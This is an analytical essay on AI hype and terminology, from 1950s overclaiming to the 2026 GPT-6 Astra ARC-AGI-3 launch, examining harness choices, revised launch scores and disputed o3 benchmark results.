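The case against "agent" is stronger because sellers use the rich sense. In technical work, an agent can be any program that turns inputs into actions. The AI agents now on sale run a language model in a loop. The model outputs text, the surrounding software carries out any commands in it and stores the results, and the loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google describes agents as having "reasoning, planning, and memory" and some autonomy in making decisions. In everyday life, we would hold an agent with those abilities responsible for its mistakes, so the word can draw attention away from the company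 that built the system.

But LaCroix and colleagues go too far when they attribute the novelty of these systems mainly to relabelling. Their description of the loop would fit both a program that gets stuck after a minute and GPT-6 Astra, which can often work alone for hours. A narrow description can also mislead readers by leaving out how well the system works.

"Hallucination", the usual word for a model's invented facts, fits their theory less well because it may mislead people without serving anyone's strategy. By 1982, text-processing researchers were using it for completely wrong analyses that a program didn't flag as doubtful. In image processing, it came to mean invented detail that could be useful. Researchers in these fields weren't selling chatbots. The word wrongly suggests that a model perceives things, but it's not obvious what a company gains by telling customers that its product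 hallucinates.

### Overclaiming before 2000

According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy chose the provocative label "artificial intelligence" partly to attract attention and money. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They asked for ten people and two months, and expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

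McCarthy had approached the Rockefeller Foundation earlier that year, so the timing fits a search for money. But the article *Dartmouth workshop* also says he didn't want to have Norbert Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and a new name kept McCarthy's project separate from it. McCarthy may well have had both motives, and the name alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

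The perceptron, an early neural network, is a better documented case. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt (1958), a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced it as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". Light-sensitive points sent signals to two groups of units, and the units grew stronger with use. One group pushed the output towards 1 and the other towards 0, and the output followed the stronger signal.

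Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each group, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new square or circle correctly with a probability of 0.85. "Recognizes" therefore meant giving one output for squares and another for circles. Unless an experimenter imposed the right answers, this version tended to end up giving the same output for everything. Rosenblatt had a theorem that a modified version would form "its own concepts", which meant grouping things by similarity, but he hadn't built it yet.

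The newspapers used the rich sense. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The paper also ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He explained that the perceptron was primarily a model of the brain, and by no means a complete one.

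Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, shared the blame with the press. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to him the claim that it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduce on an assembly line. In its description of *Perceptron*, a recent history of the machine, the publisher punctum books writes that the machine's financial backers, the press and its inventor constantly oversold it.

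A grand claim followed by a modest definition looks very much like glosslighting. In his defence, Rosenblatt also warned in his 1958 article that the theory was at an early stage and that practical applications were not close. He suggested that perceptrons might one day read handwriting, respond to spoken commands and translate speech, all of which neural networks now do. But his evidence at the time was about squares and circles, so the claim about the human mind was still hype.

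Other failed claims didn't depend on vague words. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. By 1968 both predictions had clearly failed. Simon and Newell also claimed that some machines could already think, learn and create, which was much harder to refute because there was no deadline or agreed test.

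The predictions damaged the field's reputation anyway. In 1972 Britain's main funder of university science asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He added that the publicised predictions had gone beyond what most researchers expected. Respected scientists were still writing to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. An overview written decades later for an online copy of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funder, which lasted almost a decade.

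Lighthill, who had spent two months studying the subject, was too pessimistic about some things. He wrote that recognizing handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach" and saw poor prospects for commercially useful machine translation, but both are now routine.

McCarthy argued in his reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, that Lighthill had overlooked AI's main scientific aim, the study of problem-solving itself. But he conceded that faith in general problem-solving schemes, including Simon and Newell's, had led to mistaken published predictions, and he asked inventors to express their hopes more cautiously. He also complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He was specific about his own expectations, and stood to lose £250 if chess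 programs had not got beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978.

### Names that assume the answer

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called labels such as UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. He was more worried about their effect on the programmer, who may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". Melanie Mitchell later revived the phrase in a list of fallacies about AI, according to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

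McDermott's remedy, a meaningless name such as G0034, can also be used to test an announcement. OpenAI wrote that o1 "thinks before it answers". With the substitution, the claim becomes that o1 performs G0034 before it answers. o1 still does far better than GPT-4o on the AIME, but the sentence no longer suggests that the model reached its answers as a person would. If a reader then expects less of o1, the difference came from the word "thinks", since the scores are the same.

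LaCroix and colleagues endorse the remedy and want researchers to use terms with a modest, purely technical meaning. Meaningless names are hard to remember, though, and a customer can't tell from "G0034" what a product is for. Technical terms also have associations. LaCroix and colleagues describe a model's invented citation as a "statistically-likely sequence". That phrase would also fit a correct proof, but it makes the output sound like a guess.

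### The AI effect

Sceptics can use ambiguity in the same way. "It only predicts the next word" can simply describe how a language model produces text, which is accurate, or it can mean that the model can't produce anything new. When a model solves a problem that no mathematician had solved, the speaker can switch to the first meaning and say that the model did it by predicting words.

Sceptics can also change the standard by no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit called the AI effect. Lighthill listed the recognition of printed characters as part of AI, but few people today would call a scanner intelligent for doing it. People often joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. By that definition no machine could ever be intelligent, so no evidence could refute the claim that machines aren't intelligent, just as none could refute the vaguest company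 announcements.

Some changes of standard are reasonable. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy expected that a program would need to recognise "chess ideas", meaning patterns of position and play, to reach master level. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by relying heavily on brute-force search. Winning at chess therefore required less of this ability than McCarthy expected, and anyone who had shared his view could fairly decide that chess was a poorer test of intelligence than it had seemed.

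Changing the test is unfair if the critic doesn't explain what was wrong with the old one or what result would satisfy her next time. Suppose she said in 2023 that she would believe in machine reasoning once a model solved new olympiad problems. After the gold medals of 2025, she should either have accepted that models reason or identified a way to solve such problems without reasoning. "That's just computation" would not have been enough, because she knew in 2023 that the model was a computer program.

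Early critics of AI had problems of this kind too. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus, a philosopher, of a basic mistake: concluding that no program could do something because he couldn't imagine how one might. Some people had told Papert it was pointless to defend Simon against Dreyfus, because other researchers really had made false claims. But those researchers' exaggerations didn't improve Dreyfus's argument.

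### Borrowed words and horsepower

Other sciences also borrow everyday words. In physics, "work" is force multiplied by distance, so a man who holds a heavy suitcase still does no work on it. This definition may surprise students, but it doesn't help anyone sell a product. McDermott expected that people in other fields would have "equally bad faults".

LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences often start with everyday words and make them more exact. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication and wanted the new concept to be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the old one. In their example from AI, work on learning from rewards began in behaviourist psychology and influenced computer algorithms, which then helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. They think glosslighting differs from explication because the speaker exploits the word's old and new senses at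 the same time.

They add that until the 1990s such language circulated mostly among experts who knew its limits. The 1958 headlines about the perceptron, one of which they quote, are evidence against this, although far more people use and read about AI today.

The word "reasoning" is more likely to mislead customers than "horsepower", to which the essay in Quanta Magazine compares it. Engineers agree that one horsepower is about 746 watts, and every buyer knows that a car contains no horse. "Reasoning" has no agreed unit, and researchers disagree on whether its everyday sense applies to models. A customer can't be expected to rule out a meaning that many experts accept. If researchers settle the question and the answer becomes common knowledge, the word could become as harmless as "horsepower".

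The everyday sense of "reasoning" may also be accurate. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that its model "is reasoning like a human would". He commits himself to the everyday sense rather than retreating to a weaker one, and experiments on chains of thought can count for or against his claim. LaCroix and colleagues largely assume that words like "reason" overstate what AI systems do. They may be right about some systems, but proofs of open problems have made that assumption much harder to defend for the best models. If a model does reason in the everyday sense, customers who understood the word that way were not misled.

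Even if a claim about an AI system's abilities later comes true, the company may have made it before it had evidence. Subbarao Kambhampati complained to Quanta Magazine that it is investment rather than science to claim abilities "because eventually that might become true anyway".

A more serious problem is that it's hard to say what would refute the theory. Under LaCroix and colleagues' definition, a researcher who writes that a model "thinks" may be glosslighting. If she adds a footnote saying that she doesn't mean human thought, they can treat the footnote as a way to preserve deniability. They call one real footnote of this kind "telling". If they can count either a caveat or its absence as support for the accusation, then neither is evidence for it.

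LaCroix and colleagues also use words with this kind of double meaning. To most people, "strategic" suggests a plan and "gaslighting" suggests deliberate manipulation, but LaCroix and colleagues explain in the text and a footnote that neither word requires intent. A company accused of glosslighting will still sound dishonest to anyone who hasn't read the definition, so by their own standard the term might itself be a case of glosslighting.

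### Evidence of strategy

The theory is easier to test if the effect of a word is separated from the conduct of the people who use it. To measure the effect, researchers could show 1,000 people an announcement with the same scores, but tell half of them that the model "reasons" and the other half that it "produces intermediate text before answering". They could then ask whether the model could plan a hospital's staff rota. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second said yes, the choice of words would have raised the share of people who expected this by 20 percentage points. This result wouldn't show that the company acted strategically, because an innocent choice of word could have the same effect.

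A company's requests for corrections are evidence of whether it is choosing to benefit from a misunderstanding. Suppose a company knows of 40 news articles that overstate its results and 40 that understate them. If it asks for corrections to 30 of the articles that understate its results but only two of those that overstate them, it is choosing to benefit from the misunderstanding. If it objects to both kinds about equally often, the ambiguity is probably innocent. Gizmodo made the kind of error to look for when it reported o1's 83% score as o1-preview's.

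A company's definition of a vague word helps readers understand a claim if it appears next to the claim, but mainly protects the company if it appears only in replies to critics. For example, an advertisement might say that an agent "makes decisions", while the terms of service say that it is only a tool and that the customer makes all the decisions. The company would then be using the rich sense of "makes decisions" to sell the product and the narrow one to avoid liability.

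Internal documents could settle the question of intent. A draft might show that test readers misunderstood "understands" and that the firm kept the word because it sold better. Outsiders seldom see such documents, but a lawsuit can make them public, as Musk's did with the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

Similar checks apply to sceptics. If a critic writes that a model "merely" predicts text, one can ask which result would make her drop that word, and whether she corrects readers who conclude that the model can't do anything new.

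## How did the GPT-6 Astra launch become an announcement of AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. One of its results was a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on social media that "AGI has arrived". The claim got broader in five steps:

1. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested it.
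2. In its announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company wrote that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3.
3. The announcement quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who said Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".
4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".
5. Huang dropped the qualifications.

"Saturates" describes performance on one test. Kamradt claimed human parity only on the benchmark. Brockman went beyond the benchmark but spoke about what it was reasonable to feel, while Huang stated as fact that AGI had arrived.

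Besides the score, Brockman considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important, according to Information Age, because it can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Huang's post is much weaker evidence. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he noted OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents, but in August he had told investors that the milestone made no sense.

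### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a design in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, and then sees what has changed. In an invented example, a key might slide a red block, and a wall might vanish once the block covers two grey squares. The player has to discover both rules and the aim, which is to get past the wall. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

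The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from books or websites would help as little as possible. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test leading models.

The score depends on how many moves a model needs. For each level,

level score = (human moves / model's moves)².

The human figure is roughly the median for test players who finished the level. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with five levels is

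game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + 3 × S₃ + 4 × S₄ + 5 × S₅) / 15.

Suppose people need 20 moves on every level. A model that matches them on the first four levels and gets stuck on the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. A model that finishes all five levels but needs 40 moves on each scores only 25%. ARC Prize also limits the credit for using fewer moves than people, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Only moves in the game count, so calculating between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

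ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers measure different things. ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished, so the 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would score 100% under the benchmark's scoring formula. OpenAI, which had an interest in a low figure, later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones. That was still far above any model's score in March, but the slogan made the gap look about twice as wide as it would have on a single scale.

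If anything, Kamradt's "human parity" understated the result. ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. But Astra was far more expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus small bonuses.

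### Two harnesses and two scores

A model retains nothing between moves unless its harness puts earlier text back into the context. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden chain of thought and condenses the older parts of the record into a summary when it gets too long (compaction).

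OpenAI had been arguing for these settings since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tried to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's harness had discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and needed about a sixth as much output.

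| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, scored without it. That nearly thirteenfold increase reflects changes to both the model and the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recommends comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, both without the adapter, which is still an eightfold increase in two months. With the adapter for both models, the score would have roughly tripled, from about 30% to 99.9%.

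The improvement from 7.8% to 99.9% is 92 points. The new model accounts for 55 of those points if one changes the model before the harness, and about 70 if one changes the harness first. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model, and The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's contribution.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to the table that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness. On launch day, a forum user called intenex also quoted a note in which OpenAI gave the 30% estimate for Sol, and complained that the table still showed 7.8%. But many readers never see a footnote. Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?* repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, though it doubted that Astra was AGI. The Next Web had also repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, as it later admitted. Buntz (2026) got it right on launch day by putting the lower figure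 first in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

The strangest figure in the table is Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", a near-perfect score on what ARC Prize calls a reasoning benchmark. The setting controls how much hidden text the model produces before it answers, so Astra could still have worked through a problem in its visible replies or within the network. The result suggests that these games didn't require a long hidden chain of thought once the model had a good record of what had happened, but it doesn't show that they required no inference. ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's two settings separately, so it's unclear how much each one helped.

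### Which harness is fairer?

When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize refused to use any special harness for official scores. It wanted each model to start like a person who walks into the test centre knowing nothing about the games. If engineers who know the games can write software for them, the score partly measures the engineers' work. ARC Prize had good evidence for this concern. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

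OpenAI's settings are different because the company sells them to all its customers and didn't design them for puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said in July that harnesses made for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings were fair if any customer could use them. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but accepted this if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

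The comparison with people is another reason to use the adapter. ARC Prize's human players could remember what they were thinking on the previous move. Someone who forgot her plan after every move and had only a few notes would probably do much worse, but we wouldn't conclude that she was bad at learning games.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect a difference between models. It also lets outsiders read the notes a model keeps, whereas the adapter preserves reasoning that only the provider can see. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. This may be true, but the human players didn't have to meet that extra requirement.

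The adapter score is more useful to customers who want to know what Astra can do, since the product has those settings, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Neither purpose justifies testing the new model with one harness and the old model with the other. After the launch, ARC Prize decided to publish both scores with labels.

A perfect score with a harness was also less unusual than the announcement suggested. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built, up from a score of 30.2%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the public games in July. The July result is weak evidence of ability, because ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying recorded human moves.

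### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organization pointed out that the real world is more complex and open-ended. Another co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

However, ARC Prize had encouraged the inference that it now rejected. The benchmark has AGI in its name, and its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A near-perfect score will therefore lead many people to conclude that the gap has closed. ARC Prize answers that each version of the benchmark tests a weakness of current systems, and that new versions will look for the weaknesses that remain. Such a test can rule out AGI but can't confirm it, because a system that passes may still have weaknesses that the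 test doesn't cover.

The result also gave sceptics a reason for caution, because it showed within six months that the scores below 1% in March were not a lasting limit of language models. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep using more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games, but Astra used fewer. Another user in intenex's forum thread quoted Chollet as saying that he had expected a leading model to saturate the benchmark in about a year, and that it took half as long.

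### Scores that changed after publication

Several other figures in OpenAI's announcement changed on launch day and afterwards. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. On an internal test of how often models invent facts, Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Other changes made Astra look less impressive. Two Claude models gained between one and two points on a health test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal hacking test doubled to 11.5%.

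OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give users the best estimate of how the available models perform. It told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Fable 5.1's score fell by more than that, nearly ten points. But the published FrontierMath percentages all match a test of 41 problems, so the fall probably represents four problems.

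Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to reporters to 99.9% on the published page. ARC Prize measured both scores with the adapter, the lower one at maximum effort and the higher one at high effort. OpenAI probably just switched to the higher one, because it reports each model's best score at any effort level.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get a better score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious and told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. The revisions are weak evidence of manipulation, since some favoured competitors and OpenAI reversed several of the others. Reuel and Hardy's more serious complaint was that the system card gave almost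 no details of the test for invented facts, not even the number of questions. Without that number, an outsider can't judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

### Flat results on a broader index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines results from many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Astra scored 61.2 on it, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI included these figures in its table. The Next Web adds that Astra's rate of invented facts fell from 92% to 51% on one of the firm's tests, but that Astra did worse than Sol on a set of economically valuable tasks. Astra also cost 75% more per task at maximum effort.

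Astra could still be better than Sol despite the flat result on the Artificial Analysis index, because an average can hide large improvements on some tasks. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 41.4% on office workflows against Sol's 18.1%, and 64.6% on scientific computing tasks against Sol's 22.4%. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of its index the next day, so the old one may have been too easy in places to show the difference between the models.

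The index results count against treating Astra as the start of a new era. AGI means artificial general intelligence, so a broad index is more relevant to the claim than one set of games. Anyone who believed that AGI arrived with Astra would have to explain why it hadn't already arrived with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out the same week and scored higher on the index.

### What Brockman and Altman said

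At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman imagined looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. He said the answer would be about this time, and "I think it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler predicted that this line would be in every headline, and Axios used it in one.

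Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman had called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources. Asked how significant it would be to declare AGI, he answered, "I don't think it matters". But in the same interview he suggested that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. According to Axios (2026), he told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent new things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". He had also gone back and forth in a 2026 Forbes profile. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes him as saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later he explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one".

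Altman's and Brockman's remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can think a term is badly defined and still have a view on whether it applies. But OpenAI could benefit from both. Brockman's remark attracted attention, and the company could answer objections to it by citing Altman's view that the word means very little. This resembles the strategic use of ambiguity that LaCroix and colleagues describe, though nothing public shows that the two men planned it, and they may simply disagree.

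In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman praised Alan Turing for proposing a test instead of relying on the undefined word "intelligent". He could have done the same at the briefing by naming a test for AGI and reporting Astra's result. OpenAI once had a reason to avoid precision. According to Fortune (2025), Wired reported that people at the company had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later. That reason disappeared in April 2026, when the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract ended.

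### Two critics of the announcement

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He doubted that any single test could measure AGI. He also promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, given how unevenly models perform, but he didn't name any of these things, so his prediction still needs evidence. He also assumes a strict standard, by which a system isn't AGI if it fails at even one such thing.

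Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation and governance of AI at the University of Sydney, objected that the publicity "moves far too quickly" from results on particular tests to an AGI era. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. Her question about memory matters because Astra scores either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what it can remember between moves.

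Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because the term has no stable definition or agreed way of measuring it. This is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but it doesn't show that Astra isn't AGI, because that would also require a definition.

Walsh suggested a motive for the announcement. He agreed with Altman that AGI is a marketing term but said OpenAI still needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The motive is plausible and a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

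### From AGI to superintelligence

Other companies caught up on ARC-AGI-3 within about two months. ARC Prize lists these scores among its results:

| Model | Company | Date listed (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2 September | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 29 September | 96.37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 97.72% |
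| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 17 November | 100.00% |

The benchmark no longer distinguishes between the leading models, but many other models still score well below them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results use either the standard harness or the Provider Adapter, but it doesn't identify which was used for each score. The newest models probably ran with an adapter, as Astra did for its 99.95%, but a strong enough model might reach such scores without one. GPT-5.6 Sol is still listed at 7.78%, from the standard harness. Readers who look up how fast models improved in 2026 will therefore find the same mismatched comparison as in OpenAI's launch table.

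OpenAI's leaders have since turned to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. To enforce these limits, the companies would need an agreed way to measure how smart a system is. ARC-AGI-3 can't provide one, because three companies' models already score above 97%.

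## What happened when outsiders checked other launch claims?

ARC Prize had tested GPT-6 Astra itself, so people argued about what the score meant, not whether it was correct. After some earlier launches, independent testers had to wait months for the model and then got a much lower score than the company had announced. Usually both scores were correct but came from different systems, which many readers mistook for the same one.

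### o3 and the ARC puzzles

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1, in a livestream. ARC Prize joined to present o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark than the games of ARC-AGI-3. Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024.

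The higher score was very expensive. On 100 tasks, o3 used 5.7 billion tokens. At $80 per million tokens, the price of a later version called o3-pro, the run would cost

5,700 × $80 = $456,000,

or $4,560 per task. The cheaper run comes to about $26 per task, and a person costs about $5. ARC Prize had to guess at these costs because o3 had no price yet, and its guesses moved a lot. In March 2025 it raised its estimate for the expensive run from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported, before it settled on the present figure.

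OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the 63 unanswered tasks as failures would give a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first.

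ARC Prize ran the December test itself, on tasks that were not public, so the later drop from 88% to 53% doesn't show that the first score was false. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers couldn't get as much computation per question. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. This broke no rule, because those tasks exist to teach the format, but ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 35-point drop came from each difference.

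For four months, the best-known fact about o3 was a score that no customer could reproduce. A year after the preview, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task, in a post quoted by Willison. Unlike the o3 preview, GPT-5.2 Pro was on sale, and it cost about 390 times less per task.

ARC Prize had expected the cost to fall quickly. It had also written in December 2024 that o3 was not AGI, and that early data suggested it would score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The released model scored less than 3%.

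### o3 and FrontierMath

At the same event, OpenAI announced o3's score on FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that every model on the market scored below 2%, while OpenAI got over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings".

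Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, in line with Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have tested on an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

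The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Assuming that the new set included the old one, o3 would still have scored 15.5% (45 out of 290) if it had failed all 110 additional problems. Differences in the model, the computation or the harness must account for the rest. Chen had mentioned the heavy use of computation, but few people outside the field would have understood from his phrase that they couldn't buy the system he meant.

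In January 2025 the public learned how closely OpenAI was involved with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark launched in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

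In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, Meyer (2025) reported that Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company would not use the problems for training. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to look closer to AGI than it was. The same week, Sam Altman complained on Twitter that hype was "out of control again". Less than three weeks earlier, he had posted a six-word story that began "Near the singularity".

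There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that such training could be detected. Suppose a model solved 30% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but only 10% of the other 50. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance, so it would raise a serious suspicion that the model had been trained on the solutions. Outsiders could run this comparison on a released model, but not on the December version of o3, which OpenAI did not release.

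The benchmark also had faults. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced corrections to 135 of the original 350 problems and the removal of 12 more, 42% in total. A model that solved a problem got no credit if the answer key was wrong, so some of the disputed scores were probably too low.

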